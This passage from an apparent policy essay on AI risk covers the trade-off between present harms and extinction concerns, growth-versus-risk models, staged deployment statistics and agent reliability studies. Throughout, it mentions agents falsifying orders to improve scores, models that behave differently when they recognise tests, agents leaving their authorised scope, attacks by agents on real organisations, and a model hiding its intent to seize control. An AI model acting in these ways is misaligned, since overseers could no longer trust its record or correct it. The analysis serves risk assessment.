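The more serious charge is about institutions, which have limited time and money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) split this charge into four effects that talk of extinction supposedly has: it attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

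They judge the argument largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in generative AI investment. Technology executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who played down the risks of their products. As for legislation, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

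One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check their evidence. Its weakness is that it consists of examples, which go out of date. California passed a law on catastrophic risk the year after the veto. This shows that one year's bills are weak evidence of a legislature's priorities, though it doesn't show that the state neglected deepfakes.

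O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, gives examples on the other side. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today", and he said little in response to questions about privacy and copyright. Governments also moved discussion of AI into national security forums, where civil rights groups are not represented. O'Shaughnessy worries that this leaves the people who know most about present harms without a say.

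These are real cases of powerful people talking about future AI when others wanted to discuss current products. It's harder to say what Congress would have done if they hadn't. O'Shaughnessy himself points out that disputes over privacy and fairness in automated systems go back decades, long before superintelligence came up in Washington, so something else must also have held legislation back.

Neither he nor Swoboda and colleagues measure how institutions divide their time and money. A proper test would count hearings, regulators' staff and research grants for each kind of harm, then compare places where talk of extinction surged with similar places where it did not. Without such a test, the claim is weak as a description of the public and unproven for institutions. It would be much more plausible if a regulator had moved its fraud or discrimination staff to work on catastrophic risk without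 replacing them.

### How large a share should the extreme risk get?

Some diversion of effort may be justified. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers there estimated the chance at around 1 in 100. Price thinks those who want to set aside existential risk from AI carry a similarly heavy burden of proof.

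A critic could reply that by this logic any sufficiently awful story deserves attention, however far-fetched. Price answers that practical decisions have to rely on experts, and that leading AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. This rebuts people who would give the risk no attention. It doesn't settle how much attention the risk should get, which is mostly what the distraction claim is about.

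In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from evidence that Americans behave as if avoiding one death were worth about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year, if the spending worked. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Spending on that scale would compete with other public programmes, including those that address present harms. It would also require enough useful safety work to fund, and early on there may be far too few competent researchers to use the money.

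### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

The two concerns compete less if present harms can themselves lead to catastrophe, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being one itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries to build or use worse weapons.

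Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen concentrate on two effects of AI that don't require superintelligence, or even human-level AI. AI shifts power between states, companies and citizens, and it damages the information people rely on. For instance, fear of losing an AI race can make governments cut corners on safety and stop cooperating on other dangers, even if the AI they are racing for turns out to be disappointing.

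The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the general pattern accumulative existential risk, in which smaller harms weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock. She contrasts this with decisive risk, which comes from a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Suppose AI-generated fraud makes people distrust messages from their bank, and fake videos make them distrust officials. Each problem is tolerable on its own, but then a pandemic starts and too few people believe the health warnings. A regulator that had reduced the fraud and the fake videos would also have reduced the risk from the pandemic.

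This is a good reason not to treat present harms as a minor issue, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe plausible causal chains without estimating how likely they are. Almost any social problem could make almost any disaster somewhat worse, so if that were enough to make something an existential risk, the label wouldn't help set priorities. For example, invoice errors weaken a firm, but preventing human extinction is not a good reason to fund invoice checks. The argument is much stronger for AI that damages society's means of recovering from a disaster, such as public trust, independent courts or the ability of rival governments to negotiate.

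Dealing with present harms isn't necessarily enough, either. For example, training office staff to spot biased decisions doesn't address the risk of a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Swoboda and colleagues argue that one has to study extreme scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. They are responding to the argument that AI is dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness and greed, so fixing those would make special work on superintelligence unnecessary.

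### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who reject each other's priorities can still support the same measure. In 2021, the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps reach what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Judges reach one when they agree on a verdict but not on the theory behind it.

Baum had suggested three common projects five years earlier. AI researchers would come to treat benefit to society as the aim of their field, more of them would work on preventing harmful side effects, and governments would hire people who understand the technology. The second project remains especially relevant. Baum's examples of harmful side effects were a military drone that kills civilians and a stock-trading superintelligence that attacks people. The invoice agent that rewrites orders to improve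 its score is another example.

Such agreements are most useful when a measure takes few resources and both sides would want it for a long time. They're fragile when the two sides' reasons imply different end dates. People with different positions on superintelligence agreed that the online retailer should keep its engineer, but their agreement lasted only until the agent had gone a year without a fault. Allies who agreed only to "keep the engineer" will disagree at that point, and each may accuse the other of bad faith.

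Shared measures also don't remove disputes over priorities. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased and abusive text from training data. This can help a lot with present harms, but someone worried about loss of control may think it does nothing to stop an agent from learning to cheat in later training. A laboratory with one team for both jobs still has to decide which comes first.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

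Delay brings a sharper conflict, since it could deprive people of wealth and perhaps years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone.

Suppose consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be a person's wellbeing, or utility, from consuming c, with death counted as zero. Society should then choose the T that maximizes e^(−δT) × u(c).

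Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c), the added chance of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. Society should continue while the gain exceeds the cost and stop when they are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio is currently about 6. It rises as people get richer, because additional consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

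With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Jones tries several assumptions about this, and the table shows the results for two of them, with c measured as a multiple of today's consumption.

| | Logarithmic utility | Bounded utility |
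| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility, u(c) | 6 + ln c | 7 − 1/c |
| Value of a year of life | 6 + ln c | 7c − 1 |
| Consumption when that value reaches 10 | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so becoming 55 times richer is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. With bounded utility, wellbeing can never exceed 7, and people today are at 6. Even infinite wealth would improve their lives by only a sixth, so society should stop after four and a half years.

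If the annual risk doubles to 2%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't start the AI under either assumption. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up". Since doubling one of them changes the answer from 40 years to none, nobody should use the model to set a date, but it is useful for showing which disagreements matter.

In a second version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. If wellbeing has a ceiling (bounded utility) and the AI brings 10% growth, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate through better medicine, that limit rises to 29%. Longer lives directly offset the years that extinction would take away, whereas extra wealth adds little once wellbeing nears its ceiling. Amodei's story about his father is therefore a better argument for speed than the promise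 of wealth.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which gives each person the same odds of dying. But only extinction ends every later generation and everything people hoped to leave behind, and anyone who cares about that should accept less risk than Jones's figures allow.

The model also leaves out safety research. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, assumes AI growth of 30% and adds the option of a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it postpones so much growth. But the losses are around 0.4% of the value of the future, while the largest gain is 3.27%. He also calculated the best length for a pause and at first found that few cases justified one. In August 2025 he reported an error in that calculation, and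 his corrected code favours pausing in more cases.

### Do today's agents carry any of the risk?

In Jones's model, growth and danger both come from the single decision to use AI. Today's agents clearly produce some of that growth, but whether they add to the danger is much less clear.

Rearranging his condition gives a break-even risk. At today's value of life, using an AI is worthwhile if its annual extinction risk is below g/6. If agents like those already on sale add half a percentage point to growth, the break-even risk is 0.5%/6, or about 0.08% a year, roughly 1 in 1,200. If these agents carry no extinction risk, the model gives no reason to hold them back.

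An invoice agent can't kill everyone, and it plausibly adds to the risk only through the small help it gives its developer. That added risk is probably far below 1 in 1,200 for a single firm, and low even for all such firms together if developers would build the next model anyway. People who share Christiano's fears would put the risk from agents that write training code inside an AI company well above the break-even line.

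A policy that stops new models but lets everyone keep using the old ones would therefore give up less than Jones's model suggests. It would keep the growth from current agents and lose only the extra growth from more capable ones. Delay would still conflict with present benefits, but much less. The conflict would grow again if a pause lasted so long that people missed cures only a stronger system could find.

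Present harms also matter here because they reduce g. If fraud, errors and lost skills cancelled out the half-point of growth, the break-even risk would be zero and no added danger would be acceptable. People who fear extinction therefore have their own reason to want an honest accounting of what agents contribute.

### Timing for people who are alive now

Bostrom, whose 2014 book did so much to spread the worry about superintelligence, has since made one of the boldest arguments against long delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. They will live another 40 years on average. He assumes that a superintelligence could develop medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate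 launch raises life expectancy compared with never launching whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. But the limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so it is more useful to compare launching it now with launching it later. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. For most of the parameter values Bostrom tries, the best delay is less than ten years. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then study it directly. He therefore favours developing superintelligence quickly and pausing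 for some months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment.

The best launch date also depends on test results. In Bostrom's model, a developer that launches early if its system keeps passing tests and waits if it keeps failing does better than one that commits to any fixed date. But tests are much less useful if the system recognises them, as Astra often did. And if a pause covered only public release, the developer could still use the system internally.

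In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it ignores future generations, and that most people would never accept a large risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss.

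Bostrom anticipated the first objection. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he left out an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that it would matter for deciding which timing is best overall. Haggstrom considers this an evasion, because policymakers may act on the half that Bostrom chose to publish. The objection about consent is harder to answer. Old and ill people gain most from speed, while healthy young people lose less by waiting, so a single date makes one group accept the risks the other prefers. The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that voters want slower development than AI researchers do.

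A concrete proposal shows how much turns on the size of the risk. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose researchers include Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Suppose it would otherwise arrive in 2026. On Bostrom's assumption that 1 in 40 people die each year, about 30% of those alive now would die during the 14-year wait. Take two cases:

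- If the wait cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, the share of people who reached the new era would fall from 80% to about 67%.
- If it cut the chance from 50% to 20%, the share would rise from 50% to about 56%.

So even someone who cares only about people now alive should support the delay if Christiano's 50% estimate is roughly right, a takeover would kill everyone, and 14 years of work would more than halve the risk. Someone who starts from a 20% risk would reach the same conclusion only if they cared about future generations or doubted the 1,400-year figure.

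### Who may see, use and study powerful models

The AI Futures Project also wants more transparency from laboratories and power spread across more companies and countries. Spreading power would make delay harder, because three laboratories are much easier to hold to a slowdown than thirty. But if only three laboratories exist, a great deal depends on the people who run them. Several other measures that might prevent a loss of control would also concentrate power in this way.

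#### Monitoring and privacy

Somebody has to look at what agents do to notice when one has left its authorised scope or a criminal is using one. But agents' records hold a lot of other people's private information. An invoice agent's log, for example, contains suppliers' bank details and staff emails. A firm that deletes the log after a week can't reconstruct a fraud that took three months, but keeping everything for years exposes far more data to a thief who gets in.

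Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen list state surveillance as one way current AI shifts power away from citizens, through facial recognition, predictive policing and software that claims to read emotions. A state that searched everyone's conversations for signs of dangerous AI projects would need much the same tools. This could reduce the existential risk from those projects but increase another, because people may be unable to correct a government that nobody can resist.

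The conflict depends on what the monitors look at. A treaty that counts large collections of AI chips, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, would reveal far less about individuals than reading users' conversations does, because nobody keeps thousands of specialised chips at home. Monitoring hardware is the better choice where it works, but it won't catch a person who misuses an ordinary account.

#### Hacking tools and the people who defend against them

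A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. A developer that restricts such a model to vetted customers keeps it from most criminals, but also from a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software. A maintainer like the one AISI's test agent tried to deceive might need a strong model to examine suspicious code, but would probably be far down the list of customers.

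Restricting a model makes most sense when it gives defenders a head start. Suppose vetted firms get the model six months before attackers have something equally good. If those firms repair widely used software and share the fixes, people without access benefit too, but if they protect only their own systems, everyone else will be exposed when the six months end. A developer that restricts a model for safety should therefore be able to explain how the resulting fixes will reach people outside the programme.

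Keeping hacking tools from defenders for too long could also worsen the risk of loss of control, by leaving the internet easier for a rogue agent to take over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in through ordinary weaknesses in computer systems, so repairing those weaknesses gives any future rogue agent fewer systems to break into.

#### Closed models, open research and concentrated power

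If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can study, adapt and run the model without permission. The developer can't withdraw the weights if someone later finds a dangerous use for them. This is the best argument for keeping the most capable models closed, and it applies to both concerns, since fraudsters can strip the safeguards from a published model as easily as anyone else.

But outsiders need access to a model to check it. A researcher who wants to know whether a hiring agent discriminates, or why an agent cheats, may need to examine the model's internals as well as its answers. If the developer decides who gets access, it can turn down its critics. Howard's worry about laboratories that keep their best models for themselves also becomes more serious as models improve. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook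 restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A company that controlled the only superintelligence would have much more leverage.

Licences for training advanced models raise the same problem. O'Shaughnessy warns that they would make it hard for small firms and open-source projects to compete with large companies. Exempting small models would protect these developers, but when California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, he said that smaller, specialised models can be just as harmful. A tool that wrongly cuts off people's benefits, for example, may need very little computing power. A licence based on model size therefore suits concern about superintelligence but misses many present harms. A licence that covered every harmful use would impose heavy paperwork on small developers.

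Legislators can avoid part of this conflict with two separate rules. One would cover the training and internal use of the few most capable models, where keeping the weights secret may be necessary. The other would cover uses such as hiring, benefits and payments, regardless of model size, and would give affected people and researchers a right to test the results. Neither rule would settle who should control the most capable models. Keeping a model closed is safer only if its owner is trustworthy, and publishing its weights is safer only if nobody who obtains them can use them to do irreversible damage. Both conditions get harder to meet as models become more capable.

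## What a record of safe deployment can and cannot show

A retailer might stop reviewing its agent's changes after a year without problems, and a developer might release a powerful model because weaker ones did little damage. Both are relying on a record of safe deployment. The retailer may well be right if the record is long enough and next year's work resembles last year's. The developer's inference is weaker because the new model may be able to do things the old ones couldn't.

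### Starting small and widening

Staged release means giving an agent few users and low-stakes tasks at first, watching what it does, and correcting its faults before giving it more to do. Nobody can foresee every fault, so it makes sense to find them while they do little damage. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says the company discovered the strategy after hesitating to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because of worries he now considers misplaced. He wants OpenAI to start cautiously and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. This leaves open how much evidence each step needs.

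For the invoice agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the firm measures before going further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow | Works on copies of the invoices while a clerk does the real job | How often agent and clerk disagree, and which of them was right |
| Approval | Proposes changes, which a clerk accepts or rejects | How many proposals the clerk rejects, and what each would have cost |
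| Limited action | Corrects records for ten suppliers, but pays nobody | Errors in a random sample, attempts to leave its scope, and the time staff need to reverse a mistake |
| General use | Handles all suppliers and pays up to £500 at a time | All of the above, plus losses and suppliers' complaints |

The firm should count an attempt to leave the authorised scope as a failure even if a control blocked it. Otherwise a clean record may only show that the controls worked, and the next stage removes some of those controls. The firm also has to look for failures, because many are easy to miss. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on simulated office work and found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records. An agent might update the wrong customer's booking and report that the job was done. Counting only error messages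 and complaints would miss some of these cases, so somebody has to recheck a random sample by hand.

Corrections need checking too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is one developer's log of 118 failures by coding agents, nearly all from a six-week period. In 20 cases, an agent had stated a wrong fact. After the fix, the same kind of failure recurred in ten cases and did not recur in one, and the outcome of the other nine is unknown. Out-of-date documentation accounted for another 48 failures and kept causing failures throughout. One person's log can't establish general rates, but it is a good reason to wait and see whether a fix has held before moving to the next stage.

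### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails on each run with probability p, and one run's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

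The table applies the rule to the firm, counting each of its 412 monthly invoices as a run.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time the firm needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 412 | 1 in 137 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 61 years |

A company whose agents do a million runs a day would collect 30,000 runs in about 43 minutes. But at that scale, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures every day, so the evidence would have to meet a higher standard.

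A firm can also use the rule to decide how fast to expand the agent's work. After n clean runs, the bound still allows about three failures in the next n. If the agent handles the same number of invoices in the month after a clean one, the bound allows about three failures, or £1,500 if each loses at most £500. With ten times as many invoices, it would allow about 30 failures and £15,000. A firm that can bear a loss of £3,000 should at most double the volume.

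A record can still be useful after one failure, since a single failure in 30,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. But a firm that keeps checking the figures and widens deployment as soon as they look good is more likely to act on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule designed to avoid this. It tracks an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure, and testing ends once that bound falls below a limit chosen in advance. The rule suits staged release, because a firm can prepare for the failures it knows about, but it assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the agent will meet later.

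Long tasks need much better performance at each step than short ones. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Errors per step | 100 steps without an error | 1,000 steps without an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

Agents sometimes notice and fix their own errors, so they can succeed more often than these figures suggest. But an error can still do harm if the agent fixes it only after sending a payment.

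A clean record may be almost worthless as evidence about rare and serious harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that passes a safety test of 520 prompts without giving a harmful answer. This result would be 0.77 times as likely if the model's true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000 as it would be if the rate were 1 in 2,000, so it hardly helps to tell the two rates apart. But 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 by the usual 5% standard. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, concludes that ordinary tests can establish a good deal about common harms but very little about rare ones.

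A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. If a trap catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, passing it once multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A trap that catches safe and unsafe models at the same rate provides no evidence of safety, however high that rate is.

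### Capability has outrun reliability

Agents' average success rates have risen quickly, but a firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised also needs to know whether it will keep succeeding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and splits them into twelve measures.

| Aspect | What they measured | What they found |
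| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs reach the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Results varied between runs in all models |
| Robustness | How far success falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates good runs from bad | Recent models' confidence matches better, but they don't reliably recognise their own failures |
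| Safety | How often an agent breaks the rules of its task, and how seriously | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers then reworded instructions, changed the tools' formats and made some tool calls fail.

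Their consistency measure separates reliability from capability. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because both results are predictable. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. An agent that always fails on handwritten invoices is easy to manage because a clerk can process those. If the agent instead fails on one invoice in five at random, the clerk has to check them all.

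Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on GAIA. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

Two small sets of tasks can't represent all the work that agents do, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. In *New Paper*, a post about the February draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan considered whether reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy when agents work alone on high-stakes tasks. They noted that reliability would be perfect within three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about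 as hard as the one before.

Later studies confirm the gap in some kinds of work. Li and colleagues gave models 507 tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success on one run | Tasks completed on all 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 is nine points behind Claude Opus 5 at completing a task on a single run, and 30 points behind at completing it on all 20 runs. If Opus had the same 66.5% chance of success on every run of every task, it would complete all 20 runs of a task about 0.03% of the time. It did so on nearly half the tasks, so its failures cluster on particular tasks, which a firm can find and give to people.

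The gap is much smaller in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of requests to business software. Requiring success on all five runs lowered the leading models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points from their average run, but lowered the score of the small model gpt-5.4-mini by 26.3. The leading models are still erratic on harder work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but on all five runs for only nine. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15. A firm would choose Opus if it can check several attempts and keep the best, but Astra if it needs a single attempt to be right.

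An agent's own confidence is still a poor guide to which runs need checking. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that five OpenAI-based agents succeeded on 93% of runs but gave an average confidence of 32%. A firm that had a clerk check every low-confidence run would save little work.

AI agents' reliability lags behind their capability on difficult and open-ended tasks, but the best agents may already be dependable on some routine ones. To find out whether an agent is dependable on its own tasks, a firm has to run them repeatedly.

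### When the past stops being a guide

The 3/n rule holds only if future runs resemble the recorded ones and each run adds fresh evidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for agents, warns that audits don't test the assumptions behind such certificates.

A new model version breaks the first assumption. The record applies to a particular model with particular instructions and tools, and the supplier may replace that model long before the firm has 30,000 runs. If the supplier updated it every month, the firm would never get a bound tighter than 1 in 137 for any one version. The firm can reduce the problem by running old invoices through each new version, especially those that once caused trouble. This catches known faults that return but may miss new ones.

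A record of safe deployment does not show how an agent will behave with wider permissions. Thirty thousand clean runs by an agent that could only read records do not show how it would handle payments. Even with the same permissions, a good record may not predict performance when the agent's environment changes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents on ordinary tasks and on versions of those tasks with added hazards. The five best models' success rate fell from 92.9% on the ordinary tasks to 46.3% with the hazards. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks and first with the hazards, so a record from ordinary conditions may not identify the best agent for hazardous ones.

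Many copies of an agent can also fail together. If a big supplier changes its invoice format, every copy may misread it on the same day. At a million runs a day, an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean 100 failures daily, which a help desk can handle, or a million failures on a single day once every 27 years. In the second case, several years without a failure would be normal and would provide almost no information about the bad day.

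Repeating the same tasks also makes a safety record look stronger than it is. For one Claude model, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes 78% of the variation in repeated scores to differences between tasks, and the rest to chance differences between runs of the same task. Suppose that figure applied to a firm's 30,000 clean runs, with 20 runs of each of 1,500 tasks. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 19 × 0.78, or about 16, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,900 independent runs. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 1 in 630 instead of 1 in 10,000. Testing more varied tasks would lower that bound much more than further repeats would.

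Finally, models increasingly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues warn, and may behave differently in them. Staged release is a partial remedy because its cases are real, but an agent that can recognise a test may also recognise a pilot in which a clerk approves every change. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that one choice, so more tests of the same kind reveal nothing further.

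### Do the lessons carry over to superintelligence?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be able to correct the first serious failure of a superintelligence. Staged release would then work well until the most important step, when it would fail.

A clean deployment record can't distinguish a model that would seize control if it could from one that never would, as long as both are too weak to succeed and the first can detect that it is. Both behave well under those conditions, so a clean record is equally likely from either, whether it contains 30,000 runs or 30 million. This reasoning assumes that the unsafe model waits. One that overestimated its chances, or took small advantages along the way, would show unsafe behavior early.

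Others expect capability to rise in steps small enough to give warning. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, its worst failures should be only a little worse, and people can prepare for them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in May 2025 that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Altman, whose company relies on such steps, concedes that AI's behaviour will become increasingly difficult to predict.

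METR used similar reasoning in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It extrapolated the trend in capabilities to judge the risk from models up to six months ahead, but limited its conclusion to cases without a break in the trend. That limit is reasonable for ordinary progress, but people who fear recursive self-improvement expect such a break. The conclusion also doesn't cover a dramatic acceleration, which Bengio and colleagues consider plausible up to 2030, along with a slowdown or progress at the current rate.

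The steps in AI capability have so far been fairly regular, but they have become larger relative to the time people have to learn from them. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, the length of task that models can handle was growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Over a six-month pilot, that is growth by a factor of about 3.2 rather than 1.7, so by the time the pilot's lessons are ready, they concern a system well behind the latest one. The post includes a forecast that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

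Steady improvement can also produce a sudden change in what a system can do. Suppose taking over a computer network required 1,000 steps without an error. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 100 per step would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate to 1 in 1,000 would raise its chance to 37%. Someone who tested only the whole plan would see almost no successes before the agent became dangerous, but someone who tested 100-step plans would have seen the less reliable agent complete 37% of them. People would therefore get warning from gradual improvement only if they measured performance on the parts of a dangerous task as well as the whole.

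In 2026, agents broke into real organisations while the damage was still limited, and METR judged a small rogue deployment plausible before anyone had reported a large one. These warnings count against the idea that dangerous behaviour must stay hidden until it is too late. They are weaker evidence that warnings will always come, since an agent that successfully concealed its overreach would not appear in the record. Fewer such incidents could mean that models had become safer or better at hiding what they do.

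A warning also has to change what people do. OpenAI's response to the outage of 4 July did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Waiting is riskier when the harm is irreversible, because the conclusive evidence might be the harm.

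Some lessons probably carry over to later models better than others. If an incident reveals an open internet connection in a test environment, closing it is useful for any later model. But if one model is found to stop when it recognises a real target, developers have to test for that behaviour again in each new model. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that even a well-sealed environment only blocks the methods its builders could think of, and a superintelligence might find others.

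Predictions made before each new model arrives would be better evidence. Researchers could put a model in situations where it would gain by breaking a rule, study how it behaves, and publish how often they expect its successor to break the rule. If such predictions stayed accurate over several generations, including in kinds of situations not used in training, it would be reasonable to expect the lessons to hold for one more generation. Repeated wrong predictions would support Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Even a long run of accurate predictions would leave some doubt about the first system that people couldn't stop, because the predictions would have been tested only on systems that people could stop.

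## Limiting what an agent may do: permissions, approvals and stopping

A firm can't tell from an agent's clean record how the agent would behave with powers it has never had. But the firm can decide which powers to grant, which actions need a person's approval and who can stop the agent. These limits reduce the damage from a bad action whatever its cause, whether the agent misreads an invoice or falsifies an order to improve its score.

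In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published a detailed guide to setting such limits, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, knew of no other formal framework written specifically for agents. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

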